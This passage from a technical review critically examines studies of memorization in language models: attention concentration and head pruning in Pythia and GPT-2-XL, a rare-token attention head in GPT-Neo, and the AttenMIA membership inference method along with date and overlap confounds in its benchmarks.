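The difference in confidence was much greater. In Pythia, the top token was typically about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up on memorized text, compared with about 7 times on other text. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the texts. They counted a sequence as memorized only if the model's most probable token was correct at every step, which favours text on which the model is confident. But the size of the difference also shows that the memorized text was much more predictable to the model,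 which could affect attention whether or not the model is reciting.

### Missing details about the measurements

The study does not specify the k used for the attention measurements, the tokens they cover or the logarithm base used for entropy. The published numbers rule out some possibilities.

The first attention row of any text is saturated in every head because its single weight equals 1. Counting that row for 20,000 texts would give every head at least 20,000 saturated rows, but Pythia's average on non-memorized text was 15,990. The count must therefore have left out the first row or covered fewer than 20,000 texts.

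After pruning, Pythia's mean entropy was 3.65 on memorized text and 3.69 on other text. These values are too high to be averages in nats over every position of the test texts. The longest text in any of the three tests is 100 tokens, with prefix and suffix combined at k = 50. Even if every attention row were uniform, the mean entropy over those 100 positions would be only 3.64 nats. Either the study used a different base, probably 2, or it measured only later positions or longer inputs. If the base was 2, Pythia's gap of 0.1325 would be 0.092 nats and GPT-2-XL's gap of 0.0222 would be 0.015 nats.

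Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not mention excluding the first position from any measure, so attention sinks could affect all three attention results.

They also give no standard deviations, confidence intervals or significance tests. With thousands of texts, even a gap of 0.022 could be statistically significant. If mean entropy varied between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each set had 5,540 independent texts, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.004. But memorized texts are often variants of one another. If the memorized set contained only 100 independent templates, the standard error would be about 0.02, nearly as large as the gap. Even a significance test that accounted for this would not show whether the gap came from recitation or from predictability.

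### Switching off heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro attached a gate to each head to choose which heads to remove. The gate multiplies the head's output by 1 when open and 0 when closed, so closing it removes the head's contribution without changing the model's weights. Each gate is controlled by a trainable number α. The sigmoid function σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1, and the gate is open when σ(α) is above 0.5.

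A switch between 0 and 1 gives training no slope to follow. The researchers therefore used the hard gates to compute the model's predictions and the smooth values σ(α) to work out how to adjust α. The training objective was

max(0, L_gated − L_orig − ln r) + λ Σ σ(α),

where L_gated and L_orig are the prediction losses with and without the gates. The first term penalizes gates that increase the loss by more than ln r. With r set to 1, the allowance was zero. The second term adds a small cost for every open gate, with λ = 0.0001, so training tends to close gates that the model can do without.

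Training began with all gates open and ran for 1,000 steps on batches of eight texts. One set of gates was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers kept the gates from the step with the lowest loss relative to the complete model, then measured performance on separate text from the same benchmark.

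As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and averaged the results over five selections. The table shows how the WikiText gates affect sequences memorized at k = 32.

| Model | Heads kept | Recited before | Recited after learned pruning | Recited after random pruning | Perplexity before / learned / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 |
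| Pythia-2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 |

Learned pruning cut recitation by 82% to 91% in these tests, while the models predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than before. The LAMBADA gates removed fewer heads and had a smaller effect. With these gates, Pythia-2.8B kept 775 heads and still recited 6,995 sequences.

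A fall in recitation means little by itself. Randomly pruned GPT-2-XL recited even less than the version with learned gates, but its perplexity of 147 indicates that it could barely predict text. In Pythia at k = 32, the models with learned gates recited less than the randomly pruned ones despite predicting Wikipedia text much better, so general damage is not the whole explanation. This advantage did not hold at every prompt length. At k = 50, Pythia-2.8B still recited 4,770 sequences after learned pruning and 4,661 after random pruning.

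For GPT-2-XL, the study reports the same counts of 140, 330 and 910 for random pruning to 471 heads and to 642 heads. This part of the control looks like an error, because separate experiments are unlikely to match exactly at all three values of k. One set of counts may have been copied from the other table.

The exact-match test may also exaggerate the effect. After pruning, Pythia-2.8B still recited 14% of sequences. A model would reproduce that share of 32-token suffixes if it had a constant 94% chance of getting each token right, given no earlier mistakes. A small loss of accuracy per token could therefore cause a large fall in recitation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern during Pythia's training, where complete 32-token recitation lags behind the memorization of individual tokens. Biderman and colleagues'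 memorization score, the share of suffix tokens that the model gets right, would show how much of each passage survived pruning.

The choice of benchmark could also explain some of the fall. Each pruned model was tested only on the benchmark used to select its heads, so its performance on other kinds of text is unknown. Gates trained on Wikipedia would tend to remove heads like the one in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that is active on computer code but inactive on Wikipedia. The model could then recite less code because it had become worse at code in general. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* instead chooses which heads to switch off separately for each input. Testing the pruned Pythia models on non-memorized code from the Pile would show whether they had lost a general ability.

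### Attention after pruning

If recitation depends on sharp attention, a model that recites less should show a smaller attention gap between the two sets of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated their measurements after pruning with the WikiText gates.

| Model after pruning | Entropy on memorized text | Entropy on other text | Entropy gap | Ratio of saturated rows | Logit margins, memorized / other |
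|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.65 | 3.69 | −0.0427 | 1.22 | 3.60 / 1.86 |
| GPT-2-XL | 3.53 | 3.43 | +0.1048 | 1.32 | 3.86 / 1.76 |

In Pythia, the entropy gap shrank by about two thirds. In GPT-2-XL it reversed, so attention was on average more diffuse on memorized text than on other text, though saturated rows were still more common on memorized text. Margins on memorized text fell by 59% in Pythia and by about half in GPT-2-XL, while margins on other text changed little.

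The reversal is possible because saturation counts only the sharpest rows, whereas mean entropy covers all of them. Consider two invented sets of 100 attention rows, in which some rows put all their weight on one position and the rest spread it evenly:

| | Memorized text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with all weight on one position | 13 | 10 |
| Remaining rows | 87, each uniform over 64 positions | 90, each uniform over 50 positions |
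| Mean entropy (nats) | 3.62 | 3.52 |

The memorized set has 1.3 times as many saturated rows, yet its mean entropy is 0.10 higher because its other rows are more diffuse. These differences are close to those in the pruned GPT-2-XL. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest a similar explanation, in which heads are mostly diffuse but occasionally focus sharply on memorized text. They did not test it.

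Mean entropy also rose steeply on both kinds of text. On memorized text, it went from 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia and from 1.27 to 3.53 in GPT-2-XL. The researchers argue that this cannot be because pruning removed low-entropy heads, since the pruning objective does not use entropy. They propose instead that removing heads changes the input to later layers, which makes the remaining heads less focused.

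Their argument does not follow, because pruning can favour low-entropy heads without measuring entropy if the heads a model can do without tend to have low entropy. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this tendency in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Heads with a strong sink on the start token were the ones whose removal barely affected accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* uses low average entropy as one sign that a head may be inactive. Neither paper tested GPT-2-XL or Pythia, but learned gates could well remove the same kind of head in those models.

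The published totals show, however, that selection cannot account for the whole rise. Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,024 Pythia heads on memorized text summed to 2,129.5. After pruning, the entropies of the 628 remaining heads summed to 2,289.6. Since entropy is never negative, the remaining heads must have gained at least 160 in total, or an average of 0.25 per head. The gain would be this small only if every removed head had zero entropy, in which case selection would have raised the mean from 2.08 to 3.39, or 84% of the increase. In GPT-2-XL, the remaining heads must have gained at least 0.29 on average, and selection could account for at most 87% of the rise. The remaining heads therefore did become more diffuse, as the researchers claim, but selection may still have contributed much of the change.

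The same uncertainty applies to the reversed gap. The 471 heads that survived in GPT-2-XL might already have had higher entropy on memorized text before pruning, while the removed heads pulled the average the other way. Measuring the surviving heads in the complete model would settle this. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also did not measure attention in the randomly pruned models, so they cannot tell which changes are specific to the learned gates and which would follow from removing any large group of heads.

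After pruning, the label "memorized" still refers to sequences the complete model could recite. The pruned Pythia-2.8B no longer recited about 86% of its memorized sequences at k = 32, so an average over the whole set mostly describes attention when recitation fails. Comparing the 2,875 sequences it still recited with the 17,125 it did not would be more informative. Both groups come from the memorized set, so they should resemble each other more than memorized text resembles randomly drawn text. If attention were sharper on the sequences the pruned model still recited, the case for a link with recitation would be stronger, though those sequences might also be the most predictable.

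### Retrieval or idle heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro interpret the results as a sign of retrieval. In their account, several heads attend to the same evidence in a memorized passage and together increase the model's confidence in the next token. Pruning removes some of these heads and weakens their combined signal. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Idle heads could produce the same attention results. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that heads in layers 4 to 11 of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small put an average of 56% of their attention weight on the first position. They measured only the second half of each 40-token text, because early tokens have so few positions to attend to that they would inflate the average. Many heads therefore come close to sharing the same most-attended position even without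 recitation.

A difference in first tokens probably does not explain GPT-2-XL's results. When Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the first token's own vector but kept its position vector, the sink stayed as strong. When they replaced the first position vector with the second, the first position's share of attention fell from 56% to 2%. Gu and colleagues found the same dependence on position in GPT-2-XL, where swapping the first position vector with a later one moved the sink to the later position. If sinks are stronger on memorized text in GPT-2-XL, the cause is more likely to be in the later tokens, which determine how much each head has to do.

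In the toy transformer of *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, the attention head put its weight on the start token wherever the feed-forward layer could make the prediction alone. If the feed-forward layers of a large model can likewise predict the next token of a memorized or highly predictable passage, more heads could become inactive and put their weight on the attention sink. This would raise both the saturation count and the agreement between heads, even though these heads would not be retrieving anything from the passage.

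Pruning would then reduce both measures by removing idle heads, and agreement would fall faster because it counts pairs. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that having fewer saturated heads could explain some of the fall in agreement, but they have not measured how much.

Switching off idle heads, which add almost nothing, should leave the output nearly unchanged. Since recitation fell sharply, at least some of the removed heads must have contributed to it, or to the general prediction of such text. But the study does not show whether those were the saturated heads. A more direct test would remove saturated and unsaturated heads separately, in equal numbers and with a similar effect on ordinary text, and compare how much recitation each removal prevents.

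## The GPT-Neo attention head that follows rare tokens

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined which heads change during recitation and which words those heads attend to, details that averages over a thousand heads do not show. The study used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 heads. It found that replacing a single word of the prefix can stop the model from reciting a passage, and that one head attends mainly to the rarest tokens in the prefix. Together, these findings suggest that a model recognizes a memorized passage by its rare words, but the paper gives much less evidence for a connection between them than for either finding alone.

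### The memorized paragraphs

GPT-Neo, like Pythia, was trained on the Pile. Stoehr and colleagues took a published sample of 100-token paragraphs from the Pile and removed those containing common boilerplate words such as "copyright" and "license", as well as those in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct. This left 13,450 paragraphs. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and generated the next 50 by greedy decoding. Their exact-match score is the number of tokens the model gets right before its first mistake.

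The model scored the full 50 on 442 paragraphs, which makes them k-extractable at k = 50. The researchers classed the 12,422 paragraphs with a score of 10 or less as non-memorized and left the remaining 586 out of both groups. The filters removed some of the licences and repetition common in other memorized sets, but the paper's memorized examples are still formulaic. They include invitations to subscribe to newsletters, a baseball trademark notice and fragments of web page code.

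### Replacing one token at a time

To find the tokens that recitation depends on, Stoehr and colleagues replaced each token in a paragraph's 50-token prefix, one at a time, with a random token from the model's vocabulary. After each replacement, they let the model continue for 50 tokens and recorded how far the exact match fell. They restored each token before replacing the next.

In some memorized paragraphs, a few distinctive "trigger tokens" had a very large effect, even early in the prefix. The paper's main example is the word "email" in an invitation to subscribe to a political newsletter. Replacing this word, about 20 tokens before the suffix, made the model go wrong at the suffix's sixth token instead of reproducing all 50, which lowered the exact match by 45.

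The exact-match score can exaggerate such a loss because text after the first mistake doesn't count. In another newsletter example, the altered prefix led the model to write "03" where the original has "three actions". The model then reproduced the rest of the printed continuation word for word, but its exact-match score was still zero.

Stoehr and colleagues also averaged the results over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized paragraphs. Replacements near the end of the prefix did the most damage in both groups, and memorized paragraphs were harder to derail. (For non-memorized paragraphs, the baseline was presumably the model's own original continuation, since these paragraphs matched the training text for ten tokens at most.)

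Predictability could explain the difference between the groups. Greedy decoding produces a different output only when another token becomes the most probable. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the gap between the two most probable tokens was very large on the memorized text they tested and small on other text. Stoehr and colleagues similarly suggest that non-memorized paragraphs easily change into equally likely paraphrases.

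The "email" example also fits this explanation. The loss reported for that paragraph implies that the model gave the suffix tokens a geometric mean probability of 34%, the lowest of the paper's five memorized examples, compared with 77% for the trademark notice. The clearest trigger token therefore comes from a passage that the model recited with relatively little confidence, where a small disturbance is more likely to change the output.

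Other studies seem to contradict the finding that memorized text is robust, but they disturbed the models differently. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added random noise to the output of the first layer. Later layers partly corrected the noise, but less fully on memorized sequences. This noise affects every position at once, whereas replacing one token leaves the model 49 intact tokens from which to identify the passage.

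Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied GPT-Neo 125M with the same prefix and suffix lengths, using 4,047 memorized passages from Wikipedia. They changed the signals on selected connections inside the model and found it easier to stop recitation than to start it. They think this contradicts Stoehr and colleagues. However, both results could be correct, because Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized with non-memorized text and did not compare stopping recitation with starting it.

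### From gradients to one head

Replacing tokens only shows which parts of the prompt matter, so Stoehr and colleagues used gradients to find which parts of the model matter. A gradient measures how much the prediction loss would change if a weight changed slightly. They computed the gradient of the loss on the suffix for every weight. Each layer has 50 weight matrices (four for each of the 12 heads and two in the feed-forward network), and they scored each matrix by its largest gradient. Gradients were smaller overall on memorized paragraphs, as expected for text the model already predicts well, but a larger share of them was in the lower layers.

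They then repeated the analysis with a different objective, which increased the loss on a memorized paragraph while penalizing any change to the model's predictions on non-memorized ones. In both analyses, the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. The numbering starts at zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.

The value matrix affects what a head passes on, not where it attends. The gradients therefore suggest that changing what head 2 passes on would strongly affect the loss on memorized paragraphs. They do not show that the head's attention was sharper on those paragraphs or went to different tokens.

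As a check, the researchers fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Ten training steps on these weights removed more memorized text than ten steps on all the weights, and changed the model's other continuations less. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. The comparison confirms that the gradients identified weights that matter for recitation, but it does not isolate head 2, because those weights could be anywhere in the network.

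Stoehr and colleagues conclude that many components are involved in memorization, but later summaries sometimes overstate their findings. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* describes the GPT-Neo study as removing memorization by fine-tuning a single head, and *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites it as locating memorized text in attention heads. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the head as strongly associated with memorization, which is closer to the evidence.

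### How the head's attention varies with token frequency

Stoehr and colleagues found head 2 through its gradients, then looked at where it attended. For each paragraph, they used the attention row at the start of the suffix, which shows how the head divides its attention over the 50 prefix tokens. In the political newsletter example, head 2 put much of its weight on words such as "Washington", "Subscribe", "email" and "offers". Heads 3 to 11 in the same layer favoured punctuation and common words.

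The gradients at the head's value vectors showed a similar pattern, with large values at "Subscribe" and "Washington" and small ones at the full stop and the "of" beside them. This evidence is only partly independent, because the gradient at each value vector contains that token's attention weight as a factor, so tokens that receive little attention will generally have small gradients too.

To test the pattern more widely, the researchers counted how often each of the 34,562 different tokens in their corpus occurred. They ranked the tokens in each prefix from the rarest (rank 0) to the most common (up to rank 49) and added up the attention that each head gave to each rank across the paragraphs. Head 2 had the strongest bias toward rare tokens of any head, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and frequency.

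A correlation this close to −1 shows a very regular trend, but not how strong the head's preference for rare tokens is in any one paragraph, because totals over thousands of paragraphs can hide a lot of variation. Suppose a head's average weight falls steadily from 0.03 on the rarest token to 0.01 on the most common, while individual weights vary independently around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.03. The correlation between weight and rank would typically be about −0.2 in a single paragraph, but stronger than −0.99 for the totals over 13,450 paragraphs.

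Ties slightly complicate the −0.97 figure. A prefix with repeated tokens has fewer than 50 ranks, so some paragraphs add nothing to the attention totals for the highest ranks. This can lower the totals for common tokens in every head, whatever the head attends to. The contrast between head 2 and the other heads is therefore more informative than the −0.97 alone.

An attention sink probably does not explain the correlation, because a sink on the first token would not produce a preference for rare tokens. This measurement is therefore less likely to be distorted by attention sinks than average entropy is.

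But the correlation is poor evidence about recitation, because it pools every paragraph in the corpus, and only 442 of the 13,450 (about 3%) are memorized. The −0.97 mostly reflects the head's behaviour on text that the model does not recite. If head 2 completely ignored token frequency on the memorized paragraphs, the totals would barely change.

Linking the head's preference for rare tokens to recitation would require comparing its attention to those tokens in memorized paragraphs and in matched controls. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports this comparison. *Localizing and Controlling Paragraph Level Recitation* (Stoehr, 2024), which describes the published code, lists a notebook on attention heads but does not mention the comparison either.

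### A similar head in translation models

Heads that follow rare words also exist in models that are not reciting. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. They focused on the encoder, which reads the English sentence and has 6 layers of 8 heads. To estimate each head's importance, they traced the score of the model's top output token back through the network, dividing it at each step among the parts that contributed to it. In all four models, one head in the first layer was much more important than the others in that layer, and it attended to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

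In the model trained on film and television subtitles, the head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences whose rarest token was among the 500 most frequent in the data. Subtitle sentences average about 8 tokens, so random choice would pick one of the two rarest about a quarter of the time. The other three models used sentences of about 24 tokens, and their heads pointed to one of the two rarest more than half the time, compared with about 8% by chance.

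A preference for rare words can evidently serve a more general purpose than recitation, since translating a new sentence does not require a model to reproduce its training text. Rare words usually provide more information about a sentence's topic than common ones do, which helps with translation and with predicting what comes next. When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder of the subtitle model from 48 heads to 17, a head that favors rare words was among those left. Head 2 in GPT-Neo may serve a similar purpose on all text. It could still matter more when the model recites, if the words that indicate the topic also help to identify the exact passage.

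The translation models also show that a head can follow rare words without attending sharply. Voita and colleagues measured each head's average maximum attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol. Important heads usually had a high average. The one clear exception was the rare-word head, which was the most important in its layer despite a low average. Unlike GPT-Neo's heads, the heads in these encoders can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Even so, a rare-word head need not have unusually low attention entropy, and a search limited to saturated rows could miss it.

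### The "bag of its rare words" hypothesis

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that head 2 might contribute to recitation by helping the model recognize a paragraph from its rare words, regardless of their order. The model would use this "bag of its rare words" as a signature for finding the paragraph in memory. An attention head could plausibly compute something like this, because if most of its weight is on the rare tokens, its output mainly reflects which rare tokens are present.

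The hypothesis does not require low entropy. A head that divided its attention evenly among six rare tokens would give each a weight of about 0.17 and have an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. A head that always attends to the preceding token would have zero entropy without indicating recitation. If the hypothesis is right, the useful sign of recitation would be which tokens the head attends to rather than how concentrated its attention is.

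The newsletter example supports the hypothesis less than it first seems to. The word "email" occurs twice in the prefix, and replacing the earlier copy disrupted the recitation. The later copy, the second-to-last token, was still there, so an unordered list of the rare words would still have included "email", although a signature that gave more weight to repeated words would have changed.

Replacing a token with a random one also adds a word to the bag. Most of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary are rare, so replacing even a word like "the" usually introduces a new rare token, which head 2 would presumably attend to. If the signature had to match closely, a replacement almost anywhere in the prefix should disrupt recitation. In the paper's example, only a few positions had large effects, so the look-up would have to work despite extra rare words but still be sensitive to the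 loss of particular ones.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest the idea as a possibility but do not test it. One test would be to swap the positions of rare words within a prefix. A model that relied only on an unordered signature should still recite the passage, as long as the last few tokens stayed the same so that the text could continue naturally. A second test would be to replace each word with an equally common one, which would keep the number of rare words the same.

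### Attending to a rare token and depending on it

A head can attend to a rare token even if recitation does not depend on that token. If one of five distinctive words in a prefix is missing, the other four may be enough to identify the passage. The greater robustness of memorized paragraphs is consistent with this redundancy.

Recitation can also depend on common tokens. In one of Lasy and colleagues' examples, the memorized text about a Polish weightlifter continues with a full stop and a new sentence, but the model predicts "who" instead and then continues differently. Both tokens are common, yet the choice between them determines whether the model can continue the memorized text. The averages in the replacement experiment also show that a token's distance from the suffix matters, regardless of how rare the token is.

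Stoehr and colleagues could have compared the two more directly with their own data. They had 50 memorized paragraphs with 50 prefix positions each, so they could have compared head 2's attention weight on 2,500 tokens with the fall in exact match when each token was replaced. They do not report whether the two are correlated, or whether replacing rare tokens did more damage on average than replacing common ones. "Email" was a trigger token that also received attention from head 2, but this is only one example from one paragraph.

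In the appendix, the researchers used activation patching to study the replaced tokens in 50 paragraphs. They ran the model on the original and altered prefixes, copied internal activity at the replaced token's position from one run to the other, and measured the effect on the first output token that the replacement had changed. The researchers say that patching identified different components than gradients did. Gradients at the replaced tokens were also large in the keys and queries of layer 2, one layer above head 2. Head 2 may still play a role, but these results suggest that trigger tokens also affect the output through other components.

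Even a strong correlation between attention and damage would not prove that the head retrieves the passage, because replacing a token changes the input to every head. A better test would leave the token in place and set only head 2's attention weight at that position to zero. If the model then failed to recite the passage, but still recited it when the head's weight was instead set to zero on a common token that had received equal attention, this would show that recitation depends on the head's attention to the rare token.

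### Evidence from other models

No published study appears to have repeated the rare-token measurement in a larger or newer language model, so the evidence for a rare-token head linked to recitation comes from one model with 125 million parameters. Lasy and colleagues chose the same model, partly to allow comparison with the earlier work, but they report their main results as numbers of connections and do not examine whether the heads involved favour rare tokens. *Don't Forget!* found that zeroing one first-layer head stopped most recitation in a Pythia model, but did not test what that head attended to.

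Chen and colleagues tested the widest range of models, 20 from six families with up to 32 billion parameters. They replaced one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer and checked how much of a memorized sequence the model still produced. About 1.4% of heads in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 ranked among the most important fifth for every kind of text, while no heads in Pythia-12B did. Their importance formula presumably contains a misprint, because it counts the tokens that stay the same after a head is replaced, which would give the least important heads the highest scores. They did not examine which tokens the important heads attended to.

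The important heads were in similar layers in models of the same family, but in different layers in different families. A larger model from another family might have a rare-token head in a different layer, or divide the same function among several heads. A replication would therefore need to examine more than head 2 in layer 1.

Chen and colleagues also found that tokens in non-memorized sequences tended to be rarer in the training data than those in memorized ones. A detector that flagged text whenever a head attended to very rare tokens could therefore flag non-memorized text more often than memorized text. Stoehr and colleagues partly avoid this problem by ranking tokens within each paragraph, but the rarest token in a boilerplate paragraph may still be a fairly common word, such as "email".

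## Attention concentration as a sign that a text was in the training data

Zaree and colleagues studied much larger models than GPT-Neo 125M, with up to 66 billion parameters. Their method, AttenMIA, uses the attention of every head to detect whether a text was in the training data. It separates members from non-members very accurately on some benchmarks, but the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to memory.

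### Concentration in OPT-6.7B

The direct evidence on concentration is a single measurement in OPT-6.7B, a Meta model. Zaree and colleagues used WikiMIA, a benchmark of short passages from Wikipedia articles about events. Some of the articles are old enough to be in the model's training data (members), and others are too recent (non-members). The researchers computed the KL divergence of each attention row from uniform attention, which rises as entropy falls, and averaged it over each layer. The average was higher for members than for non-members in every layer. Attention in the early layers was almost uniform for both groups, and the gap was clearer in the deeper layers. The researchers call the gap relatively small in some layers but do not state its size.

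Agreement across layers is weaker support than it may seem, because every layer processes the same texts and a single difference between the groups, such as more familiar names in the older articles, could affect them all. The average includes the first position, so a stronger attention sink on members would also raise it.

Text length could also matter. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, cut their WikiMIA passages to 32 words. Zaree and colleagues give their lengths in tokens, but some of their baseline results match those of He and colleagues, so they may also have cut the passages by words. If so, member and non-member passages could have different numbers of tokens. For a head whose entropy doesn't depend on length, 10% more tokens would raise the divergence by about 0.10 nats.

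### What the classifier uses

AttenMIA does not use this concentration measurement to make its predictions. It uses two other sets of features.

The first set, called transitional features, compares each head's attention matrix (all its rows for one text) with the matrix of the head with the same number in the next layer. Three features measure consistency: the correlation between the two matrices, the overall size of their difference, and the average KL divergence between corresponding rows. The other two measure drift. For row i with weights a_ij, the barycentre, or average attended position, is

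c_i = Σ_j j a_ij.

The drift is the absolute change in c_i from one layer to the next, and the features are its mean and variance over the rows. For example, if a row is (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) in one layer and uniform over the same four positions in the next, its barycentre c_i moves from 1.3 to 2.5, a drift of 1.2 positions.

Attention can be consistent without being concentrated. Two heads that both attend evenly to all available tokens have identical attention matrices, so they are perfectly consistent even though their entropy is at its maximum. The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary, so a head has no special relationship with the same-numbered head in the next layer. The features therefore capture a distinctive pattern in the model's attention on a text more than they measure how sharp or stable that attention is.

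The second set measures how attention changes when the text changes. Zaree and colleagues drop tokens at fixed positions, replace some with unrelated words, or put an unrelated non-member text in front. They then average the KL divergence between the original and new attention rows for each head.

A small neural network learns to classify texts from these features. It trains on four fifths of a benchmark's labelled members and non-members and predicts the labels of the remaining fifth, repeating this with each fifth in turn. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 4,960 transitional features per text. The network can use any consistent difference between the groups, in either direction, so its accuracy shows that attention differs between them but not that it is sharper on members.

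### Accuracy on WikiMIA

The table gives two measures, each averaged over five models with 6.9 to 66 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The second measure is the share of members found when the detector wrongly flags 1% of non-members. RECALL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, uses changes in a text's probability when a non-member text precedes it.

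| Text length | Transitional features: AUC / members found | Perturbation features: AUC / members found | RECALL: AUC / members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.990 / 87.3% | 0.988 / 83.9% | 0.901 / 17.5% |
| 64 | 0.979 / 70.1% | 0.977 / 70.6% | 0.913 / 15.4% |
| 128 | 0.948 / 48.9% | 0.934 / 45.4% | 0.900 / 16.9% |

AttenMIA has the highest AUC at every length and a very large advantage at 1% false positives. With transitional features, the share of members it finds falls from 87.3% at 32 tokens to 48.9% at 128. Zaree and colleagues suggest that signs of memorization are concentrated in short contexts and that longer ones add noise. The drop is surprising because a longer passage gives the model more text to recognize. Detectors based on the model's output generally improved with length in tests by He and colleagues.

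A shortage of examples could also explain the decline. The shares of members found by the simplest method, which uses only the model's prediction loss, fit multiples of 1/375 at 32 tokens, 1/246 at 64 and 1/99 at 128. This suggests that the benchmark has nearly four times as many members at 32 tokens as at 128, so a classifier with thousands of features would have far fewer texts to learn from at the longer length. The 1% false-positive threshold is also very strict for such small groups. If there are about 100 non-members at 128 tokens, each test fold contains about 20, and a single false positive gives a rate of 5%.

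### Differences in date

WikiMIA takes its members from articles about events before 2017 and its non-members from articles about events after the start of 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by learning which texts are older, without detecting anything about the model's training.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easily members can be told from non-members without a language model. They first extracted the dates mentioned in each passage and labelled the passage a member if none was from 2023 or later. This found 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published result at the time. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a passage contains. It found 94.7% of members at the same false-positive rate, which implies an AUC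 of at least 0.90.

The same problem affects other benchmarks. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets whose creators had collected members and non-members after the model's release. It often had a higher AUC than the published detectors. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer text and image benchmarks it examined. It recommends treating the score of a classifier that never uses the model as the baseline a detector must beat. Zaree and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

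In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how article dates affect detectors that do use the model. They used Wikipedia articles from the same period, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the best detector had an AUC of 0.58. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, its AUC rose to 0.80. They also set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the later articles, then applied them to the original non-members. The detectors wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of those, which means that much of what they had detected was the difference in date.

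AttenMIA is more vulnerable to this problem than the methods it outperforms. A detector based on loss applies one fixed formula to every text, whereas AttenMIA learns from labelled examples of both groups, as the bag-of-words classifier does. Attention weights depend on the words in the text, so thousands of features derived from them could easily reflect its subject and date. The difference in concentration in OPT-6.7B has the same weakness, because it was measured between articles about old events and articles about new ones.

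GPT-2-XL would make a good control. As He and colleagues note, its training data excluded Wikipedia, so it should contain neither group of WikiMIA articles. If AttenMIA still separated the groups using GPT-2-XL's attention, it would be detecting a property of the texts rather than the model's memory of them.

He and colleagues defend WikiMIA on practical grounds, because someone checking what a model was trained on may well need to tell older text from newer text. A detector that relies on dates may be useful for that purpose, but it gives no information about how training on a text affects attention.

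### Overlap with the training data

MIMIR, the other benchmark, should avoid the date problem. Duan and colleagues built it from seven sources in the Pile, taking 1,000 members from each source's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set. They removed only non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. On this split, detectors based on the model's output performed close to chance for every source except GitHub.

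Duan and colleagues also tested a stricter version, keeping only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. AUC rose sharply because these non-members were unusually unlike the training data. They warn that the filter makes members and non-members different kinds of text, and advise against using it to build benchmarks. But the public benchmark includes strict versions. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) lists three settings, which allow at most 20% overlap in seven-word sequences, or at most 20% or 80% in 13-word sequences.

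Zaree and colleagues do not state which one they used. One clue is that their baseline results match those of He and colleagues almost entry for entry. The table compares AUC across the sources. The first two columns of results come from Duan and colleagues' tests on Pythia-12B, and the other three from Zaree and colleagues' tests on Pythia-6.9B. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rank texts identically.

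| Source | Loss, natural split | Loss, 20% overlap at most | Perplexity, baseline for AttenMIA | AttenMIA, transitional | AttenMIA, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| HackerNews | 0.52 | – | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| arXiv | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
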